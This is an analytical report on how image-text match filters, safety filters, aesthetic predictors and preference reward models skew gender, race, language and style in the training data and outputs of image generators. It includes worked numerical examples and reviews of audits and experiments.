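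The evidence is weaker than these examples make it look. The researchers listed the 20 words with the largest gaps in each direction, and some words in a long list will have large gaps by chance. The words that favoured men also included "texas" and "comfortable", which aren't obvious stereotypes. In a separate analysis of job titles, captions mentioning better-paid and more prestigious occupations passed slightly less often, the opposite of what one might expect from a filter that favours the powerful.

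Captions with words such as "Asian" or "Latina" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women, while captions with "European" passed more often when they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues connect this with the sexualised portrayal of Asian and Latina women in American media. Some combinations of identity words appeared in as few as ten captions, so the individual figures are weak evidence.

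The largest measured gap is between English and other languages. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. If the filter kept 30% of the whole sample, it kept only about 20% of the captions in other languages, and English's share rose to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. In general, the more common a language was in the raw pool, the higher its pass rate.

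Websites with non-Western country domains or hosted in non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. News sites from the United States and Britain had higher pass rates than those from elsewhere. Among English captions alone, the differences were smaller, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Much of the gap between Western and non-Western countries is therefore due to filtering that favors English.

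A good part of the geographic skew also comes from the web itself. Basu and colleagues found that 12 of the top 15 countries were the same in all three of their English-language datasets, including CC12M, which had no CLIP filter.

The table compares the sizes of these gaps. Its last column shows how each gap would affect a group that made up 25% of a two-group pool and had the lower pass rate.

| Groups compared | Pass rates | Ratio | 25% becomes |
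|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female faces (Rekognition) | about 29% and 25% | 1.15 | 22% |
| Male and female faces (Chicago Face Database) | 28% and 25% | 1.11 | 23% |
| Black male and Black female faces | 35% and 29% | 1.21 | 22% |
| English and other captions | 48% and about 20% | 2.4 | 12% |

### CLIP or the websites?

The audit shows that the filter changed who was in the dataset. As Hong and colleagues state, it doesn't show that CLIP scores otherwise identical pairs differently because of who is in them. The change could also arise because pictures of different groups come from different websites, some of which have better alt text than others.

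The differences between websites are large enough to matter. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. These sites sell pictures that customers find by searching for words, so they have good reason to describe them accurately. Suppose a filter keeps 70% of stock-photo pairs and 20% of all others, no matter who is in the picture. If 20% of men's pictures and 10% of women's come from stock-photo sites, the pass rates are

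- men: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%
- women: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

These invented numbers produce a ratio of 1.2, slightly more than the audit found, even though gender itself has no effect on what the filter keeps. Comparing images of women and men from the same websites would show how much of the real gap arises this way.

The filtered dataset is equally skewed under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Curators need a different scoring model if CLIP's associations cause the skew. If alt-text habits cause it, an unbiased scoring model would still produce the gap, so curators would have to set separate thresholds for different kinds of website or write new captions.

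*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to an experiment on the effect of caption language. The researchers took a 128-million-pair version of CommonPool and translated all the captions into English, leaving the images unchanged. They then filtered both versions with a Data Filtering Network, a newer CLIP-style model trained specifically to select data. Before translation, English captions were about a third of the pool but dominated the top-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the top-scoring pairs had captions originally written in other languages. The two filtered sets shared only about two-thirds of their images.

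The pictures and websites were the same both times, so the change in the captions must have caused the difference. Translation errors may account for some of it, and captions from European languages still outnumbered those from African ones after translation. But the experiment shows that a match filter rejects many usable pictures because of the language of their alt text. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment for gender or race, for example by editing the person in a photograph, leaving the caption alone and checking whether the pair still passes.

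### How much of a generator's bias this could explain

Hong and colleagues did not train an image generator on the filtered and unfiltered pools, so the effect on generated pictures has to be inferred. The average gender gap is too small to explain the most extreme outputs, such as the shortage of female scientists that *Newer Is Not Fairer* found. Women make up 48% of scientists in US labour data, and a filter with a ratio of 1.15 would reduce that share to about 45%. Reducing it to 18%, the figure for the least skewed generator, would take a ratio of about 4.2.

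The real contribution could be larger for two reasons. First, LAION-5B's filter removed around 90% of the pairs, compared with 70% in the audit. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, the gap between women and men in CommonPool is about 0.12 standard deviations, and keeping only 10% of the pairs would raise the ratio from 1.15 to about 1.23. Second, the gaps in particular occupations could be much larger than the average. This is plausible because Qiu and colleagues found that the direction of CLIP's errors depended on the profession. Testing it would require comparing the pass rates of women and men separately for engineers, nurses and scientists. The audit analysed occupations by pay and prestige, but not by gender.

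### Newer match filters

Developers still filter for image-text match. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba used two models, Chinese CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2, to remove mismatched pairs from the part of its image generator's data with raw captions. There doesn't appear to be a published audit of which people either filter excludes. Chinese CLIP learned from Chinese captions and SigLIP 2 from captions in many languages, so the strong preference for English in CommonPool may not carry over.

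The broadest comparison of newer filters is indirect. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether a model's vectors for one group, such as European Americans, were closer to pleasant words and pictures than its vectors for another group, such as African Americans. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while model size and design had no significant effect.

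Models trained on data selected by a Data Filtering Network had the strongest associations, 0.61 standard deviations above those trained on CC12M, compared with 0.40 for CommonPool, 0.36 for DataComp's filtered dataset and 0.33 for LAION. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters that improve a model's performance tend to make its biases worse.

Their figures only partly support this conclusion. CommonPool and DataComp hardly differ, but the CommonPool models used several versions of the data, so they aren't a clean unfiltered baseline. The score also combines social associations with harmless ones, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. Better-performing models had stronger harmless associations, so some of the Data Filtering Network's lead may reflect better models. All 131 models are CLIP models, which matter to image generators mainly as filters and text encoders.

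A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take the CommonPool pairs whose links still work, score them with SigLIP 2 or a Data Filtering Network, keep the top 30% and compare the pass rates with those for CLIP.

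## The case that safety filters amplify bias, and OpenAI's correction

Developers also discard images because of what they show, usually sex or violence. OpenAI tested how this kind of filtering affects generated images and described the experiment in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about preparing the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. The company trained two versions of GLIDE, DALL·E 2's predecessor, with the same settings. It trained one on the full collection of captioned web images and the other on the same collection after filters had removed violent and sexual images.

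The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but it also produced fewer women for some prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost only men.

Few comparisons isolate a filter's effect this well. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on data that still contained explicit images, with version 2.1, trained on filtered data. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images when prompted for them, but it still produced some. The two versions also have different text encoders, so any difference in how they portray women and men could have more than one cause.

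### A filter that removes too much on purpose

OpenAI trained a classifier on a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category of unwanted image, then had people label more images. The researchers chose some that the current classifier had flagged, in order to correct false alarms. To find images it missed, they trained hundreds of versions on different splits of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual examples those versions tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar images to label.

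They then set the threshold so that the classifier would miss very little, even though it would raise many false alarms. They reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more by training it on more data, but can't easily make it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy. If 1% of the dataset violated the policy, for example, and the filters caught every violation, four out of five removed images were harmless.

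Much of the skew from a filter like this can therefore come from its mistakes. It may remove explicit images of women and men equally reliably but still discard more harmless photographs of women, for instance because it has learned to treat swimwear as a sign of sexual content.

### Two explanations for the loss of women

OpenAI offered two hypotheses for why filtering removed more images of women. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. Or the classifiers may be biased because of how the researchers built them or defined the categories, despite efforts to prevent this.

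The sexually explicit captions on some pictures of women in LAION-400M give the first hypothesis some support. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) examines nude images from several Stable Diffusion models. The models always gave naked women female genitals, but cropped 54% of the male images at the waist and often drew male anatomy wrongly. This suggests that their training data contained far more female nudity than male, although the pattern was clearest in two models, Epic Realism and Dream Shaper.

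The second hypothesis is harder to test from outside. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) describes a test of Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which flags generated images as unsafe, using 4,614 captions of real photographs as prompts. Women appeared in 35% of the photographs but accounted for 52% of the flagged images. The checker flagged only 36 images, so chance could explain much of the gap. The researchers also could not tell whether the generator sexualised women more or the checker was quicker to flag them.

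CLIP may have contributed to the second problem. OpenAI reused the filtering approach it had developed for GLIDE. *GLIDE* (2021) describes classifiers that took CLIP vectors as input and were tuned to miss fewer than 1% of the unwanted images. Such classifiers can inherit any association in CLIP between women and sexual content.

Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing how often the filter removes harmless images of women and harmless images of men, using a sample labelled by people. OpenAI didn't publish such a comparison.

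### A small average shift and a large change for one prompt

OpenAI did check the effect on captions. It counted a handful of hand-picked words before and after filtering, and found that the frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The odds of "man" to "woman" therefore changed by a factor of

(1 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.14) = 0.94 / 0.86 = 1.09

An increase of 9% is small. If the two words had been equally common, "man" would have risen from 50% to 52% of their combined total. The CLIP filter had a larger effect on faces in CommonPool, where the ratio of pass rates was 1.15.

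Caption words, however, only roughly indicate who appears in an image. The alt text of a sexual image may contain "girl" or a performer's name, and the caption of a photograph of a female chief executive probably gives her name and title, so counting the word "woman" can miss both. The figures also combine the effects of two filters. If violent images mostly show men, the violence filter will have hidden part of the skew from the sexual-content filter.

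Even so, a 9% shift in the odds is far too small to turn "more men than women" into "almost only men". One possible explanation for the larger change is that the filter removed a much larger share of women among pictures of CEOs than among pictures in general. Another is that the generator exaggerates any skew in its data. *GLIDE* reports that guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, amplified the model's biases.

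A hypothetical example shows how the two could combine. Suppose the unfiltered model draws men in 75% of its pictures of CEOs. The table gives the share of men after filtering, first for a generator that copies the odds in its training data and then for one that cubes them, turning 2 to 1 into 8 to 1.

| Men's pass rate among CEOs, relative to women's | Generator copies the odds | Generator cubes the odds |
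|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times as high | 77% | 80% |
| 2 times as high | 86% | 96% |

At these sizes, neither effect alone comes close to producing "almost only men", but together they do. If the generator only copied the odds in its training data, the filter would have to pass men's pictures eight times as often as women's for the output to reach 96% men, which is hard to believe for photographs of executives.

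The contrast may also be partly due to chance. OpenAI didn't say how many pictures of CEOs it generated, and it describes only one training run for each dataset. Two runs on identical data can differ somewhat, so without repeated runs it's unclear how much of the change for a single prompt was noise. OpenAI also presented the prompt as an example of amplification, so the average prompt probably changed less. The experiment is good evidence that safety filtering can amplify gender bias, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the typical effect.

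Safety filters may also have affected datasets whose skew researchers have attributed to the web. Before Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, safety classifiers had removed nearly four times the share of images that OpenAI's filters did. If those classifiers removed more images of women than of men, the researchers counted that loss as part of the raw data's skew.

### Undoing the filter with weights

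OpenAI wanted to keep the filter but cancel its effect on who appears in the data. Its post illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs leaves twice as many cats as dogs. If the training program then doubles the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for every dog picture, the effect is the same as showing each one twice, which restores the balance.

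With real images, nobody has to decide in advance which groups need extra weight. OpenAI adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to estimate which of the two an image came from.
3. Give each image x in the filtered dataset the weight w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).
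4. Multiply the image's training loss by this weight.

An image with P(unfiltered) = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data. For the dogs, the classifier compares a share of 1/2 before filtering with 1/3 afterwards. It estimates P(unfiltered) as 0.6, which gives a weight of 1.5. The cats went from 1/2 to 2/3 and get a weight of 0.75. A dog again counts twice as much as a cat, and the weighted shares are equal:

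1/3 × 1.5 = 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2

Each image's weight is the ratio of its frequency in the unfiltered data to its frequency in the filtered data. Multiplying each image's loss by this weight makes the average loss over the filtered images match the average over the unfiltered ones.

The correction fails if the classifier predicts the filter's decisions too accurately. The filter keeps or discards each image according to fixed rules, so a classifier that had learned those rules exactly would give every surviving image the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on vectors from a small CLIP model. Such a classifier can detect that a broad category, such as pictures of women, has become rarer without identifying exactly which pictures the filter would remove.

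OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts where the researchers had noticed amplified bias, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. When the researchers counted each caption word by the weight of its image, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differed from the originals by only about 1%, in opposite directions, which leaves the odds of one word relative to the other within about 2% of their value before filtering. The changes also shrank for most of the other words they checked. The word counts measure the weighted dataset, though, and OpenAI gave no corresponding figures for generated pictures.

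Weights can't bring back a kind of image that the filter has removed entirely. Choi and colleagues assume that both datasets contain the same kinds of image, only in different proportions. If only a few images from a large group remain, their weights become very high. OpenAI found in the same post that its models sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-copies in the dataset. A very high weight has much the same effect as many copies, so it might carry the same risk.

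The more important limit is that OpenAI used the unfiltered web scrape, itself biased, as its reference. Choi and colleagues designed their method to correct a large, biased dataset using a small one carefully collected to be representative. In tests on celebrity faces, it reduced bias by up to about a third on average compared with simpler methods. OpenAI's correction could at best make the filtered model about as biased as the unfiltered one, which still drew more male than female CEOs. OpenAI acknowledged this, calling bias in the original dataset a difficult problem beyond the scope of the post. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a separate technique that OpenAI later introduced to make the people in DALL·E 2's pictures more diverse.

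Stricter filtering wouldn't have removed the original bias either. OpenAI had removed all images of people from the training data for the small version of GLIDE it released publicly. The model still drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

### DALL·E 3 and later generators

For the next model, OpenAI changed the filter itself. It reported in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The change enlarged the training set and, according to OpenAI, reduced the model's bias against generating women. The company again named sexualised web images and classifier bias as possible causes of the original problem, but gave no figures for the improvement.

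A looser filter can let more sexualised images into training. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, most noticeably pictures of women. OpenAI didn't test whether the looser filter was responsible. After training, it used another classifier to steer the generator away from such pictures.

Later measurements don't establish whether DALL·E 3 draws enough women or whether the filter made the difference. During the early trial, the people in users' images were mostly White, young and female. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, also got more women than men in most of their tests of DALL·E. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, for prompts requesting a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were male, compared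 with 79% for its successor, 4o image generation.

The choice of prompts probably explains some of this disagreement, since trial users could ask for women. Another likely factor is that ChatGPT rewrites prompts before DALL·E 3 receives them, and OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. Hammad and Sowah noticed such changes and suggest that they caused the female majority. To isolate the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to repeat its 2022 experiment, training one model with each version of the filter and giving both models the same unaltered prompts.

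Developers still filter for safety, but have disclosed little about the effect on bias. The 2025 addendum reports gender, race and skin tone in detail but does not relate them to data filtering, and it proposes more diverse examples late in training as a remedy. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI blocks unsafe prompts and pictures, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers for the training data, but neither reports results on demographic bias.

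Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* similarly states that the company filters out pornographic and violent content. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), on the image generator built on that model, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) both list "dataset filtering" among the safety measures, but neither gives the share of images removed or any breakdown by gender or race.

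## The case that aesthetic and preference scores amplify bias

After removing mismatched and unsafe images, developers often keep only those that a model scores as attractive. The model is trained on people's ratings, so the filter applies the raters' taste to the whole dataset. Similar models score generated images, and developers use those scores to select images, compare generators and tune them. If raters preferred certain people, or certain ways of showing them, that preference could enter a generator through its training images and again through tuning.

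### Whose taste the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor learned

LAION's aesthetic predictor estimates how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that it uses only the image's CLIP vector v. It multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ + b

The caption does not affect the score. Because the formula is a plain sum, a given shift of the CLIP vector in a favoured direction raises any picture's score by the same amount. If soft lighting causes such a shift, it raises the score of a photograph of an engineer as much as that of a fashion photograph.

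Schuhmann, who founded LAION, fitted the weights to three collections of rated images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from:

| Collection | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo contest site | 210 |
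| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings in the collection of generated images. According to its documentation, the raters probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe. The predictor puts these ratings and the contest votes on one scale of beauty, even though contest members judged each photograph against a theme, and themes such as fear drew lower scores.

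Schuhmann also tried more complex formulas. Some predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the simple one because he preferred how it ranked the images in LAION-5B.

He then scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and only 625,000 at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's first version learned from the images scoring 5 or more, about a quarter of the total. Developers were still filtering this way when Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) kept only LAION-5B images with an aesthetic score above 5 in *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pretrained MLLMs*.

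### Captions that mention women, men and LGBTQ+ people

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the 625,000 top-scoring images with those of all 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict. For a given word, it is

PMI = log (share of images with the word that score 6.5 or more / share of all images that do)

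About one in 1,900 of the 1.2 billion images scores 6.5 or more. If one in 950 images captioned "woman" scored that high, the rate for "woman" would be twice the overall rate, and its PMI would be positive. PMI is negative for a word whose images reach 6.5 less often than average, and zero when there is no association.

Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" in a caption were the most strongly associated with the top-scoring subset, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to be in that subset. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more strongly associated with it than terms for Jews and Muslims, and terms for Asian and African people more than those for Latino and European people. Searching captions for identity terms may miss white people, because captions often don't mention whiteness.

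Few examples of some groups remain in the subset. It has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender", two with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". Terms with the same PMI can have very different counts. The terms for "white" and "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, but the first appears in 9,617 captions and the second in 26. Many of the 9,617 may refer to the colour of a dress or a wall.

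Since the predictor doesn't read captions, these differences must come from the pictures paired with them. Some may come from the websites. The 25 most common sites in each set supplied 52% of the top-scoring images and 36% of the 1.2 billion, and many of the sites that joined the top 25 were places where artists and photographers show their work. If such sites have more portraits of women, a predictor that scores professional photography highly would give images of women higher scores even without responding to gender. The audit of CLIP filtering left the same question open.

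As with CLIP filtering, a stricter threshold turns a small difference in average scores into a larger difference in pass rates. In the same bell-curve model, if pictures of women scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average, they would pass about 1.13 times as often as pictures of men at a cut-off that keeps a quarter of the pictures, and about 1.44 times as often at one as strict as 6.5. Developers often fine-tune generators on the 6.5 subset, so the caption results apply directly to fine-tuning, but they probably overstate the skew in Stable Diffusion's main training set, which used a cut-off of 5.

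### A preference for realistic scenes

To learn what else the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows some of the departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
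| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western taste. Japanese art was the main exception. Of the 177 top images, 32 were by Hokusai and 23 by Hiroshige, both known for woodblock prints of landscapes.

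But the departments also hold different kinds of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median in the museum. A tendency to give photographs of pots and statues low scores would explain much of this pattern. A filter that scores paintings higher still removes more training data from cultures whose best-known art takes other forms.

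The results for 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt support this reading. Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or more, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. The predictor gave such scores to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor measures photorealism. This fits its training data, which is mostly photographs, but Impressionist paintings and Japanese prints also scored highly, so "recognisable scenes" may be a more accurate description of what it measures. The researchers also connect the high scores of images captioned "woman" with the male gaze, the tradition of depicting women to please a male viewer. The scores for paintings don't straightforwardly support this, since only three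 of 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. The predictor may give attractive portraits of women higher scores, but it doesn't seem to do the same for nudity in paintings.

### How filters that push in opposite directions combine

The aesthetic filter favours captions that mention women, while OpenAI's safety filter removed those captions more often than ones that mention men. These effects might cancel out in the number of women pictured and still change how the remaining pictures show women.

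The invented example below starts with 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men. The safety filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men, matching the drops OpenAI measured in the frequency of the words "woman" and "man". The aesthetic filter then keeps 10% of pictures of people at work and 20% of posed portraits, regardless of gender.

| | Women at work | Women in posed portraits | Men at work | Men in posed portraits |
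|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 700 | 300 | 900 | 100 |
| After the safety filter | 602 | 258 | 846 | 94 |
| After the aesthetic filter | 60 | 52 | 85 | 19 |

The share of women goes from 50% to 48% and then to 52%, so an audit that only counted women and men would find almost no change. But posed portraits rise from 30% to 46% of the pictures of women, and from 10% to 18% of the pictures of men. A generator trained on the remaining images would have fewer examples of women at work than of men at work, even though women are the majority.

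In a pipeline like Mage-Flow's, which tightens the aesthetic threshold during training, a preference for posed portraits would be strongest in the last images the generator is trained on. To check this, auditors would need to label the images before and after each filter for pose, clothing and activity as well as gender.

### What reward models learn from human preferences

A reward model scores a generated image for quality, human preference or how well it matches its prompt. PickScore was trained on the choices of web app users, who typed prompts and clicked on the picture they preferred. ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) were trained on annotators' rankings of several pictures made from the same prompt. Developers use reward models to filter datasets, to tune generators and to choose the best of several pictures.

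In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They described the faces as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

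The researchers then edited 100 celebrity photographs one attribute at a time and scored the results with five preference models. Attractiveness was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the scores from four of the models, including PickScore (r = 0.64) and HPS version 2.1 (r = 0.68). ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste. The editing tool may have changed other features too, but a newer version of HPS also gave higher scores to more attractive faces in unedited photographs (r = 0.35).

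Mannering and colleagues included LAION's predictor and CLIP as baselines, since neither learned from such comparisons. They saw no clear pattern in the attributes that LAION's predictor favoured, although earrings raised its scores and a moustache lowered them, which fits the caption results for women and men. CLIP matched faces less well to the caption "a photo of a face" when the edits added make-up, and better when they made the face look more male. This test changed the person but not the caption, so it is close to the experiment that is missing for CLIP filtering. The result agrees with the audit of CommonPool, but it covers only one very general caption.

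### What happens when a generator chases the score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it makes a picture:

1. The generator turns the noise ε and the prompt p into an image.
2. The reward model scores the image.
3. The program calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score most, and makes it.
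4. It repeats the process, 100 times in these experiments.

Each step follows the formula

ε ← ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λR(image, p)]

R is the reward, λ is its weight, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained to use. If the reward model measured only quality, the picture would become sharper or match the prompt better, and the person in it would change little.

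**Sexualised images.** The prompts for this test asked for full-body photographs of women and men in ordinary situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. A classifier labelled each picture before and after optimisation. With PickScore, the share it flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. The researchers counted even the lowest of the classifier's severity levels, so the 19 points include mild cases as well as nudity.

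Optimising for LAION's aesthetic score produced a similar gender gap in flagged images with one of the three generators. This is more direct evidence than the museum paintings provide that such optimisation can change how a generator shows women. It doesn't establish that filtering photographs by the same score has this effect, because optimisation can produce images that would never appear among the photographs being filtered.

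**Race and gender.** The next prompts each included one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. Generators rarely produce diverse people from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt for a doctor. They then optimised that noise and used CLIP and the Chicago Face Database to label the person before and after optimisation, much as in the audit of CommonPool.

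ImageReward and HPS both turned more than 80% of Black subjects into people whom the classifier labelled White. Across all non-White groups, the share was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPS and 36% for CLIP. White subjects almost always remained White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

The direction of the reward matters, because when Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the score instead, non-White subjects mostly kept their race. This counts against the objection that the starting noise was unusual and any disturbance might send the generator back to the White doctor it would normally draw. Another concern is that CLIP was used for labelling and HPS is itself a modified CLIP model, so optimising for HPS could shift the CLIP vectors more than the person's visible appearance. This can't be the main explanation for ImageReward,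 which has a different design and showed nearly as strong an effect.

The experiment by Mannering and colleagues found a gender shift in the opposite direction. They used ReNO with HPS on 300 pictures from prompts for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. Sixty-one people changed from male to female and three from female to male, and most of those whose age changed became younger. The prompts may explain the difference, since a request for a face leaves room for a preference for attractive young women, while an occupation brings in expectations about who does the job. The two experiments also used different reward models for these gender results, so finding the cause would require testing the same models on both kinds of prompt.

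### Scores that follow the labour market

To examine the scores without optimisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues used sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. For each prompt they fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

where β₂ is the difference in score between women and men. For occupations, this difference correlated with women's share of US employment. Male faces tended to score higher for male-dominated jobs and female faces for female-dominated ones. There was also a general advantage for men, whose faces scored higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, while the reverse did not happen in male-majority jobs. The differences were smaller when the picture also showed a uniform or workplace.

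Following the labour market may sound harmless, but selection can turn a correct expectation into an exaggeration. Suppose a generator draws men in 60% of its pictures of a profession that is 60% male, and a reward model consistently gives men a slight advantage. If the four pictures are otherwise equally good, choosing the best of them yields a man unless all four show women:

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97, or 97% men

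In practice, differences in image quality would often outweigh a slight advantage in score, so the real effect would be smaller. But if the selected images are used to train later models, those models may inherit the shift, and repeated selection could enlarge it.

HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". If the scores reflected a stereotype that White people are honest, images of White people would rank lowest for that prompt. Both models seem to score a picture as better when it shows a White person, almost regardless of the prompt.

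Tuning a whole generator gives more mixed results than optimising single pictures. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared two pairs of video generators before and after preference tuning. Across prompts for everyday activities, men's share rose from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. For prompts that didn't specify ethnicity, the White share rose from 91% to 93% in the first pair but fell from 83% to 78% in the second.

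Cai and colleagues also examined whether the gender shift came from the human comparisons. In the data used to train HPS, people favoured pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they favoured pictures of women for 11 of 18, a split that could easily occur by chance.

### Changing only the skin

Pictures of different people also differ in lighting, hair and background, which makes it hard to tell what a scorer is responding to. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, therefore made lighter and darker versions of the same picture by changing only the skin pixels. The test covered LAION's predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, using 54 faces generated with Stable Diffusion XL and 210 real photographs.

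On the synthetic faces, LAION's predictor seemed to score darker skin higher. Its asymmetry, which compares the effect of lightening the skin with that of darkening it, was −0.211, and a negative value means that darker versions scored higher. On the real photographs, the asymmetry was +0.032, a much smaller difference in favor of lighter versions.

Xu also measured how much the skin tone of the highest-scoring of four candidates differed from that of a randomly chosen one. The results are in degrees, with negative numbers meaning darker skin. Roughly 26 degrees equals one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale.

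| Scorer | Shift on synthetic faces | Shift on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPS version 2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

An audit that used only synthetic faces would have reported that LAION's predictor strongly favours darker skin. Xu attributes most of this apparent preference to how the generator renders different skin tones. On real photographs, the original usually scored best, and lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, meaning the scorer penalises departures from the original image and has little preference for lighter or darker skin as such.

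A control experiment supports this explanation. When Xu applied the same lightness changes to everything except the skin, the penalty from LAION's predictor was 0.81 times as large as when the skin was changed, a difference that chance could explain. PickScore behaved similarly. But the explanation doesn't fit every scorer or every change. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, and neither ImageReward nor HPS consistently scored the original higher. The test also doesn't show how a scorer would rank unedited photographs of two different people, which is the comparison involved in filtering a dataset.

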